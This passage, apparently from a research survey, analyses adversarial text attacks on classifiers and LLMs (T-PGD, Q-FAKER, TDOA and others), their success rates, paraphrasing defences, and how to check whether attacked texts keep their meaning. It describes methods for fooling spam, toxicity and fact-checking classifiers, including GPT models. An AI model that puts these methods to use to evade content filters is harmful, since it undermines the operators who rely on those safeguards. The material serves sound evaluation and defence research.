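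The approach relies on transfer, the tendency of a text that fools one classifier to fool others too. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) distinguishes transfer between models that differ in training data, architecture or both. It reports that text attacks succeed much less often when moved to another model.

The local model needs labelled training texts. *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* (2021) trains it to reproduce the victim's probabilities, which a label-only attacker cannot see. Such an attacker can instead train the model on a public dataset for the same task, or on texts labelled by querying the victim.

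### T-PGD: gradients from the stand-in, labels from the victim

A classifier converts words into vectors, which, unlike words, can be changed by small amounts. *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this to adapt projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on images that takes many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's loss. The adapted version, T-PGD, uses a BERT model as the local stand-in. BERT was originally trained to fill in masked words, and the output layer from that training, the masked-language-model head, can turn the network's internal vectors back into words.

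The attack runs as follows:

1. It masks one random word of the original, converts the text into word vectors and adds a small random perturbation δ.
2. It runs the vectors through the first layers of the stand-in (10 layers for SST-2, 11 for MNLI and 7 for AG News).
3. The masked-language-model head decodes the result into a sentence.
4. If the sentence is new and more similar to the original than any earlier candidate, the attack submits it to the victim. It stops if the victim mislabels the sentence, the similarity exceeds a threshold and no word has become its antonym.
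5. Otherwise, it runs the stand-in's remaining layers, computes the loss and its gradient g, and updates the perturbation. It then returns to step 2.

The update is

δ ← Proj(δ + α · g/‖g‖)

where α is the step size and Proj keeps δ within a fixed distance of the original vectors. Each step starts from the perturbed vectors and not from the decoded sentence. Several steps may therefore decode to the same sentence before their combined effect is large enough to change a word.

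The loss has two parts. The first rises as the stand-in assigns a lower probability to the true label, and the second penalises vectors that no longer decode to the original words. When Yuan and colleagues removed the second part, the attack made BERT misclassify every SST-2 text, but average similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

The attack uses the victim's label only to decide when to stop. The stand-in alone determines the direction of the search, so a failed query does not change it. Under the rule in step 4 as printed, the attack would never query the victim again if the decoder reproduced the original exactly, because no later sentence could be more similar. The reported average of 211 queries per text against one victim suggests that the program applies the rule less strictly.

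Yuan and colleagues attacked four classifiers, using 1,000 correctly classified texts from each dataset. These are the success rates:

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.0% | 94.8% | 93.6% | 97.3% |
| MNLI | 94.0% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 93.6% |
| AG News | 94.5% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 94.1% |

T-PGD matched or beat four score-based attacks in all twelve combinations of dataset and victim. Against XLNet on SST-2, it reached a 97.3% success rate with 211 queries per text. Three of the score-based attacks needed fewer queries, including BERT-Attack, which reached the same success rate with 67. The fourth, a word-substitution attack called PSO, needed 5,114. When limited to 500 steps, T-PGD still reached 89.3% with about 90 queries.

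A further test separated the local model's contribution from that of the victim model's labels by replacing the local model's gradients with random noise of the same size. The success rate on SST-2 fell to between 47% and 57%. So the gradients matter, but an attacker who perturbs the vectors at random and keeps querying the victim model still succeeds about half the time.

In the other test, Yuan and colleagues used T-PGD to make candidates against BERT, then submitted the finished texts to RoBERTa. Of these, 45.3% succeeded, less than half the rate when T-PGD could check its candidates against RoBERTa itself. In the same test, PSO, which uses no gradients, reached 44.7%, TextFooler 18.0% and BERT-Attack 11.0%. The high rates in the table therefore depend as much on repeated checking as on transfer.

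### How two similar models can disagree about most candidates

An attack on the local model usually stops as soon as that model's label changes, so the resulting candidates lie close to its decision boundary, while most ordinary texts lie farther away. Two models can therefore agree on nearly all ordinary texts and still disagree on most candidates.

Suppose the victim and its local stand-in are sentiment classifiers that score each text and label it positive if the score is above 0. For simplicity, the stand-in gives every positive review 3.3 and every negative one −3.3. The victim's score differs from the stand-in's by a random amount, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The two scores then fall on opposite sides of 0 for 5% of texts, so the models agree on the label for the other 95%.

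The attacker now changes words in the positive reviews until the stand-in's score drops from 3.3 to −0.2. The attacker chose these words for their effect on the stand-in, so they may affect the victim less. If they affect it half as much, the victim's average score falls by 1.75, to 1.55, and it still labels 78% of the candidates positive, although the stand-in labels all of them negative.

The attacker would do better if the changes affected both models equally, because the victim would then label 54% of the candidates negative instead of 22%. The attacker could also continue past the stand-in's boundary. At a stand-in score of −3.3, the victim's average score would be 0 and it would label half of the candidates negative, but the text would have changed nearly twice as much.

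*IDT* (2024), which alters texts to protect their writers' privacy, uses a local model to choose its candidates. It selects the text that the local model misclassifies with the highest confidence, and it queries the victim classifier once per sentence.

### Q-FAKER: no queries while generating

*Q-FAKER* assumes an attacker who knows the victim's task but sees none of its outputs. The attacker needs a labelled dataset for the same task and the language model GPT-2, which serves as both the generator and the body of the stand-in. Only a single classification layer on top of GPT-2, with about 1,000 parameters, is trained. In the experiments, the stand-in and the victim were always trained on different datasets. For example, the stand-in was trained on the Enron emails to attack a spam filter trained on the Assassin emails.

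The attack keeps the first half of the original text and has GPT-2 write the rest. Before each new word, it computes the gradient of the stand-in's loss and shifts GPT-2's internal state ten times in the direction that makes the stand-in err. It then samples the word from a mixture of the original and the shifted predictions:

p(word) ∝ p_original^(1−λ) · p_shifted^λ

With λ = 0.97, the shifted predictions dominate. The attack produces one text and has one attempt to fool the victim.

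Against BERT, the attack succeeded on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts from two datasets for detecting sensitive information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% from the two spam datasets. Texts in the first two datasets average 22 and 29 words, while the spam emails average more than 300. The half of each email that stays unchanged probably contains plenty of evidence that it is spam.

Other attacks in the comparison did far worse, but most of them had only ten queries per text. TextFooler would use all ten to rank words, so its success rate of zero is weak evidence about the value of a local model.

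The gradients may also matter less than the rewriting. In a test on toxic comments, raising λ increased the success rate only slightly. Keeping less of the original text increased it more clearly, but made the result less similar to the original. Some of the attacks would therefore probably succeed even if an ordinary GPT-2 completed the text without any stand-in.

*Q-FAKER* also submits its texts to four open language models, all small by current standards, that classify without task-specific training. On toxic posts, the attack succeeded 42% to 44% of the time against LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B, but only 8.8% of the time against DeepSeek-7B.

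### Learning from the texts under attack

There may be no public dataset for the victim's task. VDBA, another attack from 2025, builds the stand-in's training data from the texts it will attack. It sends the victim no queries, so only the texts connect the stand-in's classes to the victim's. Its highest reported success rate against language models, including Qwen2 and GPT models, is 46%.

In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) also start from the texts under attack, but they use the victim's labels. They consider victims without a fixed set of outputs. A multi-label classifier can return "joy" for one text and "joy", "surprise" and "love" for another. A language model told to choose from a list may answer "happy" when the list contains "joy" but not "happy". A local model with one output per class cannot copy either kind of victim directly.

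The TDOA attack reduces the victim's answers to a few groups. The attacker submits 50 texts to the victim and uses a public model to compute one vector for each text and another for its labels. A clustering algorithm sorts the joined vectors into three groups, and the attacker trains a local stand-in model to predict a text's group. The groups should correspond to broad categories such as positive and negative emotion.

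To make a candidate, the attack finds the group whose texts are least similar to the original. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much deleting them raises the stand-in's probability for that distant group. It then replaces the top-ranked words with synonyms, choosing those that raise the probability most, and stops when the stand-in's prediction changes or similarity falls to 0.94. Aiming at the distant group is meant to move the text well past the boundary. With multi-label victims, the attack removed 40.7% of the original labels on average, compared with 33.8% without this step.

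These are the success rates against two GPT models on tweets labelled with six emotions and on SST5, a version of SST with five classes from "very negative" to "very positive". They exclude the 50 preparatory queries.

| Dataset | Victim | One query | Five queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | GPT-4o | 40.8% | 63.7% |
| Emotion | GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 75.2% |
| SST5 | GPT-4o | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| SST5 | GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 80.7% |

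If five candidates for the same tweet each had an independent 40.8% chance against GPT-4o, at least one would succeed 93% of the time. The actual figure of 63.7% suggests that candidates from the same stand-in often fail together, or that some tweets are much harder than others.

For language models, Wang and colleagues define success loosely, requiring only that the new answer differ from the original. A change from "positive" to "very positive" counts, and as the definition is written, a change from "joy" to "happy" does too. Resubmitting the unchanged texts would have shown how often the models' answers change without an attack.

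The comparison with other label-only attacks is also unreliable. HQA-Attack and LeapAttack averaged about seven queries per text against the GPT models, although their usual budget is 1,000. Their success rates, similarities and query counts against GPT-4.1 are also identical on the two datasets, which looks like a copying error. CE Attack replaces the missing probabilities by getting a language model to state its confidence, so it needs no stand-in. It reached a 58.0% success rate against GPT-4o on the tweets with about 17 queries.

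### Task, data and architecture

Transfer between models seems to depend heavily on the task. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) found more of it on Yelp reviews than on MNLI, as Jin and colleagues had before. Sentiment classifiers probably rely on the same words, such as "great" and "awful", whereas entailment depends on how two sentences relate, and each model may learn its own shortcuts. A task mismatch may also help explain why the word-substitution attacks that Bethany and colleagues prepared on a stand-in rarely fooled the newer fact-checking systems, since the stand-in could not imitate their search for evidence.

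Training data mattered less in the experiments with T-PGD. Against a BERT victim trained on SST-2, the attack succeeded on 97.0% of texts with a stand-in trained on the same data, 96.4% with one trained on Amazon reviews and 93.3% with one trained on IMDB. But all three stand-ins were BERT sentiment models, and the attack could keep querying the victim until a candidate worked, which can hide weaknesses in the stand-in. Submitting each stand-in's finished texts to the victim only once would be a stricter test.

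*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) found that adversarial texts transferred better between models of the same type than between models of different types. Pretrained models such as BERT were harder to fool with texts made against other types, which the paper attributes to the other models' reliance on a few keywords. Transfer was also asymmetric: texts made on model A could fool B more often than texts made on B fooled A. Similarity between the two models can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. An attacker can hedge by using several stand-ins. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes methods that search for the combination of models whose adversarial examples transfer best.

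One result seems to contradict the idea that the local model should resemble the victim. Wang and colleagues replaced their clustered stand-in with models that resembled the victims more closely. They used other classifiers trained on the same dataset for the multi-label victims, and Claude for the GPT models. Attack success fell by 23 to 26 percentage points on average. Yet the clustered stand-in is unlikely to be an accurate copy of any victim, because it received only six training updates (three passes over 50 texts in batches of 32).

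The difference may come from how much the attacks changed the text. The closer stand-ins produced texts slightly more similar to the originals, perhaps because a model with many narrow labels changes its prediction after fewer substitutions, which ends the attack sooner. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of clusters from two to four, success against the GPT models rose from 38.0% to 50.4%, while similarity fell from 0.976 to 0.947. A fair test of the stand-ins would hold the number of changed words constant.

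None of these experiments measures how often the stand-in and the victim agree near the decision boundary, which the example above suggests is the agreement that matters. An attacker could measure this by submitting a few dozen texts that are borderline for the stand-in and comparing the two models' labels. Training the stand-in on the victim's labels for these texts should also bring its boundary closer to the victim's than training on the same number of ordinary texts would.

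### Paraphrasing the input as a defence

An operator can have a language model rewrite every text before passing it to the classifier. If an attack depends on one unusual synonym, the rewrite may replace that synonym and restore the correct label. Wang and colleagues tested this defence against their one-query attack, using GPT-4o as the paraphraser. For the first three victims, which are multi-label classifiers, the figures are the average share of original labels that the attack removed. For the GPT models, they are attack success rates.

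| Dataset | Input | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | As submitted | 42.3% | 52.9% | 41.6% | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| Emotion | Paraphrased | 28.1% | 27.9% | 23.1% | 21.4% | 36.0% |
| SST5 | As submitted | 32.1% | 46.1% | 29.3% | 32.0% | 50.8% |
| SST5 | Paraphrased | 20.4% | 32.5% | 21.8% | 26.5% | 44.3% |

Paraphrasing weakened the attack in all ten cases, by 13% to 48% of its original strength. It helped least when the GPT models classified SST5, where a slight change of tone can move a review into the next class. For the GPT models, paraphrasing worked better than a self-reminder, a prompt that warns the model about manipulated input. The self-reminder left the attack's success rates between 28.5% and 46.6%.

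Some of the remaining apparent successes may come from the defence itself. Paraphrasing can change the label of an unmodified text, and the test does not include paraphrased originals. Without them, an operator cannot tell how much the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary texts. The attacker in this test also had only one attempt. If the service produces a new paraphrase each time, an attacker could resubmit the same candidate until one version is misclassified.

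*Q-FAKER* instead tests a detector that tries to recognise and block adversarial texts. On a set of Amazon reviews, the detector's F1 score, which falls when it misses attacks or raises false alarms, was 82.1 for BERT-Attack and 51.8 for Q-FAKER. TextFooler's texts were nearly as hard to detect, at 55.0. Paraphrasing would probably be a weaker defence against Q-FAKER than against synonym substitution, because a faithful paraphrase would keep the new content that GPT-2 wrote into the second half of the text.

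## Whether the misclassified sentence keeps its meaning

A changed label is an error by the victim classifier only if the true label has stayed the same. What matters is therefore

valid success rate = attack success rate × share of successes that keep their true label

Researchers have used similarity scores, grammar checkers, language models and human readers to judge the texts and estimate how many successful attacks keep the true label.

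### When the new label is correct

Fact-checking is a form of textual entailment, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false claim that the American film "Reign Over Me" was made in 2010. The evidence describes it as a 2007 film, so the correct label is "refuted". The language model Mistral-7B rewrote the claim to give the year as 2007 and added that some insiders put the filming in 2005. The classifier stopped labelling the claim "refuted", which normally counts as a successful attack. But the evidence supports the rewritten claim's main date, so the entailment relation has changed and "refuted" is no longer clearly correct.

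GPT-4.1's rewrite also changed the prediction but kept the year 2010, and Cen and colleagues count it as valid. Even this is debatable, because the rewrite attributes the date to "insider reports", and evidence that the film dates from 2007 does not disprove that such reports exist.

Keeping the meaning and keeping the true label are separate requirements. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the true label. An edit can also change the meaning without changing the label. *LBA* reproduces a restaurant review in which TextHoaxer changed "my pick from the extensive menu would be the enchiladas" to "couldnt be the enchiladas". This reverses the statement, but the review still praises the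 food, prices and decor, so a sentiment classifier that labels it negative is still wrong.

### Embedding similarity

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested whether similarity scores can detect bad replacements. In AG News items that TextFooler had attacked, they replaced up to ten of the words it had changed. The replacements were synonyms in the right sense, synonyms in a wrong sense, antonyms, other forms of the same word, or random words. They used the Universal Sentence Encoder to measure how similar each result was to the original.

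Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even random common words left the score at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee explain that most sentence encoders never learned to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words. A search that maximises similarity can therefore reverse a statement's meaning while barely lowering its score. Cen and colleagues point out the same weakness when a year is changed. According to *destroR* (2025), which tests attacks on Bangla text classifiers, similarity scores can also be too high for very short texts.

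Comparing word vectors helps exclude antonyms. In the vectors that Maheshwary and colleagues and their successors use, Chiang and Lee found no antonyms among a word's 30 nearest neighbours. But on average, only 0.22 of those neighbours were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense, and 1.55 were forms of the same word. The other 27 or so had none of these relations to the word in WordNet, a lexical database. Some of them may still fit the sentence, since WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement and nobody judged them by hand.

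Even when an attack takes its synonyms directly from WordNet, it can pick one for the wrong sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a synonym for the right sense of "recommend", while "urge" is a synonym for another sense. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, which uses WordNet, and found that 20% had the right sense and 75% had a wrong one.

### Perplexity and grammar counts

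Neither perplexity nor a grammar checker compares the new text's meaning with the original's. Morris and colleagues give the example "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?", which is as grammatical as Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. Cen and colleagues note that perplexity is also of little use for comparing rewrites by language models, because nearly all these rewrites are fluent.

Grammar checkers find some of the damage from word substitution. Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool, an open-source checker, on texts from TextFooler and from GeneticAttack, an older score-based attack. LanguageTool found more errors in the attacked text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people rarely make. For example, an indefinite article before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", occurred 20 times in the originals and 294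 times in the attacked texts.

LanguageTool also misses many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it had found no mistakes and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported only 0.97 errors per item. An attack that rejects every text with a reported error can therefore still produce ungrammatical sentences, and will tend to produce the kinds that LanguageTool misses.

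The automatic scores in *LBA* have the same problem. The paper compares LBA with other attacks using the same four qualities that make up the quality score in LBA's search. Good scores therefore show that the search achieves its objective, but they are not independent evidence that the texts are valid.

### Language models as judges

*LBA* also reports two GPT-4o checks of texts that fooled BERT with the smallest query budgets. Each cell below gives the percentage of texts to which GPT-4o assigned the original label, followed by the percentage it rated "fully understood".

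| Attack | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 91.5 / not reported | 89.4 / not reported | 98.4 / not reported | 93.3 / not reported |
| Genetic search | 60.6 / 28.4 | 79.0 / 9.7 | 92.6 / 15.6 | 61.0 / 32.2 |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1 / 34.5 | 82.1 / 13.7 | 93.0 / 26.0 | 88.8 / 46.9 |
| LeapAttack | 65.5 / 33.4 | 75.5 / 12.5 | 92.0 / 22.4 | 88.9 / 32.2 |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4 / 32.8 | 73.2 / 13.1 | 92.6 / 24.4 | 89.3 / 49.8 |
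| LBA | 66.2 / 38.0 | 87.4 / 15.5 | 94.7 / 32.4 | 91.9 / 68.0 |

LBA has the highest figures throughout, although its lead over TextHoaxer in label agreement on MR is only 0.09 points. On Yelp, GPT-4o usually recovered the label of texts that it did not rate as fully understandable, probably because a long review contains many signs of its sentiment. The comprehension ratings are hard to interpret without ratings for the originals, because GPT-4o might not rate every unedited news item as fully understandable either.

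GPT-4o can disagree with the original label even when the true label has not changed, because it can make the same mistake as the victim. In another of the paper's experiments, random substitution changed the label that a model from the GPT-4o family gave to 71.68% of MR reviews within 50 queries. If the judge is vulnerable to the same substitutions, it will reject some valid adversarial sentences.

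A language model can also be too lenient. Cen and colleagues compared two automatic judges with human annotators on 400 rewritten claims. The simpler judge, which assessed each rewrite directly, accepted 69.5% of them, but the annotators agreed with only 60% of those acceptances.

AtomEval, the paper's own method, splits the original claim into small statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect its truth, such as a date or a negation. It accepts a rewrite only if all of these statements still follow from it, though the rewrite may add information. AtomEval accepted 52.5% of the rewrites, and the annotators agreed with 81% of those acceptances. The published rates imply that the annotators themselves accepted 45%, so even this stricter judge accepted slightly too many.

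Cen and colleagues then used AtomEval to recount the successful rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B, which had received no feedback from the victim. In the worst case, the attack success rate fell from 78.40% to 0.27%, because only one of the 294 successes among 375 claims was valid. But that attack's instructions told the model to remove or weaken factual details, so nearly all its rewrites were bound to be invalid. The 45% is a better guide to the five kinds of rewriting in the study, though it covers failed attacks as well as successful ones.

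### Human checks from 2020 to 2025

The wording of the question affects human judgements. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences "similar" because they differ in only a few words, even when their meanings differ. Zhao's pilot study asked about similarity, whereas SCPN's judges labelled the texts themselves. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70.

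In one of its reported successes, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, but many readers would also call the new sentence negative.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's checks stricter until people agreed, on average, that its texts kept their meaning. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, and rejected any text in which LanguageTool reported a new error. The attack's success rate on MR fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, and on four other datasets it fell by 71 to 88 points. Most of the effect came from the stricter minimum for word similarity. Without it, but with the other two checks, the rate on MR was 52.9%.

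The drop shows how much TextFooler's success depended on permissive checks. It does not mean that only about one in eight of the original successes was valid, because a minimum of 0.98 also rejects good replacements and would exclude most whole-sentence paraphrases, even accurate ones.

Later studies found similar problems in newer attacks. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants judged more than 3,000 texts, including the output of nine word-based attacks. They identified 60.3% of the adversarial texts as altered by a computer. This figure measures naturalness rather than preserved meaning, since a reader can notice an odd word and still see that a review is positive.

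*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes a score-based attack that deletes words or replaces them with a masked language model's suggestions. On short factual claims, it fooled RoBERTa almost every time, with an automatic semantic score of 0.84 out of 1. But human judges in the contest the team had entered rated a sample of the altered texts, nearly all from attacks on RoBERTa. They found that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

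Fazla and colleagues suspect that the masked language model, which suggests words that fit the context, often chose antonyms or unrelated words, and that deletions caused much of the nonsense. Their human score was the lowest in the contest, so 7% is not typical, but the automatic score did not indicate a problem.

### Correcting LBA's success rate

*LBA* provides some of the few recent human labels for label-only attacks. It uses 50 original reviews each from MR and IMDB, and 50 adversarial texts per dataset from each of five attacks. Ten volunteers labelled the texts' sentiment. At the middle query budgets, all five attacks had the same success rate, 93.57% on MR and 88.81% on IMDB. The corrected columns, which are not from the paper, multiply these rates by the volunteers' accuracy.

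| Attack | MR, original label given | MR, corrected success | IMDB, original label given | IMDB, corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 62.8% | 59% | 64.4% | 57% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.0% | 62% | 88.6% | 79% |
| LeapAttack | 67.5% | 63% | 86.9% | 77% |
| HQA-Attack | 65.2% | 61% | 88.3% | 78% |
| LBA | 70.4% | 66% | 90.6% | 80% |

For LBA on MR, the calculation is 0.9357 × 0.704 ≈ 0.66. It assumes the 50 texts are typical of all successful attacks. With so few texts, the standard error could be about 6 points, almost as large as the gap between the best and worst attacks on MR.

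The correction also treats the volunteers' average accuracy as the share of valid texts. But with two classes, a person who cannot make sense of a review still picks the original label half the time. If the volunteers recognised the label in a share k of the texts and guessed the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.704

This gives k ≈ 0.41 and a corrected success rate of only 38%.

The corrected rate could also be too low, because the volunteers may have mislabelled some texts that were still valid. The paper doesn't report how accurately people labelled the original texts. If their accuracy were 90%, a simple adjustment would raise the share of valid texts to 0.704/0.9 ≈ 78% and the corrected rate to 73%. *Double Perturbation* (2021) suggests that ordinary disagreement can be substantial. When its attack replaced words with synonyms, annotators kept their sentiment label for 85% of original sentences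 and 71% of sentences that the attack had constructed to be vulnerable.

The corrected rate of 66% is therefore a rough estimate. It covers only whether the label survived, not whether the text is readable.

### Why success rates from different papers cannot be ranked

The uncorrected 93.57% comes from a search that doesn't limit how many words can be changed, so a text counts as a success even if many changes remain.

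*PivotAttack* skips any candidate in which the share of changed words exceeds

h = min(h_max, h_base + B_rm/L)

where B_rm is the number of queries left and L is the length of the text. With 40 queries left on a 20-word review, B_rm/L is 2, so the limit is simply h_max. It tightens towards h_base only when the queries have almost run out. The paper sets h_base to 0.1 but does not state h_max. On MR, all eight attacks in its comparison with BERT changed only 5% to 6% of words on average, so they probably all had a similar limit.

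LeapAttack appears in both papers, on the same dataset, with 100 queries and a BERT classifier:

| Paper | LeapAttack's success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| *PivotAttack* | 37.6% | 5.0% |
| *LBA* | 93.57% | 16.96% |

In an 18-word review, 5% is about one word and 17% is about three. The two BERT models differed, but the limit on changes more likely explains most of the gap. PivotAttack's 47.5% in this test is therefore not evidence that it is weaker than LBA.

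Earlier comparisons had the same problem. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because TextFooler accepted worse texts. When Morris and colleagues applied the same checks to both, GeneticAttack's search did better. On MR, it succeeded on 95.0% of texts with the looser checks and 12.0% with the stricter ones, compared with 91.1% and 10.6% for TextFooler's search, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

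A fair ranking would test all attacks on the same victim classifier and texts, with the same query budget, and report success at several limits on changed words. It would still need human labels, because changing one word can change a text's true label. In "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack targets "hard" and "resist", and according to the paper, changing these words destroys the positive sentiment. If so, a classifier that changes its label is correct. The paper's human study does not show how often this happens, because participants were asked to guess which words each attack would choose.

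### How the errors of word substitution and rewriting differ

Word substitution tends to cause local errors that readers notice, such as a synonym in the wrong sense, a wrong verb form or a broken set phrase. In the restaurant review, LBA changed "top notch" to "top buttocks", which the paper presents as an example of LBA's superior similarity and fluency. Despite such errors, the sentiment often stays the same, especially in a long review where many other words express it.

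When a language model rewrites a whole sentence, the result usually reads well, and its errors are in the content. Cen and colleagues distinguish rewrites that replace a false statement with what the evidence supports, as in the film example, from those that drop or weaken a detail such as a date, a quantity or the word "only". The hedged political claims and softened insults described earlier have similar faults.

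How much an error in the rewrite matters depends on the task. Removing a film's year from a review can leave the sentiment unchanged, but removing the year from a false claim can produce one that the evidence no longer refutes. Readers who are asked only whether a text sounds natural will tend to prefer language-model rewrites, even when the facts have changed. To judge rewrites for fact-checking, readers need to see the original, the rewrite and the evidence together.
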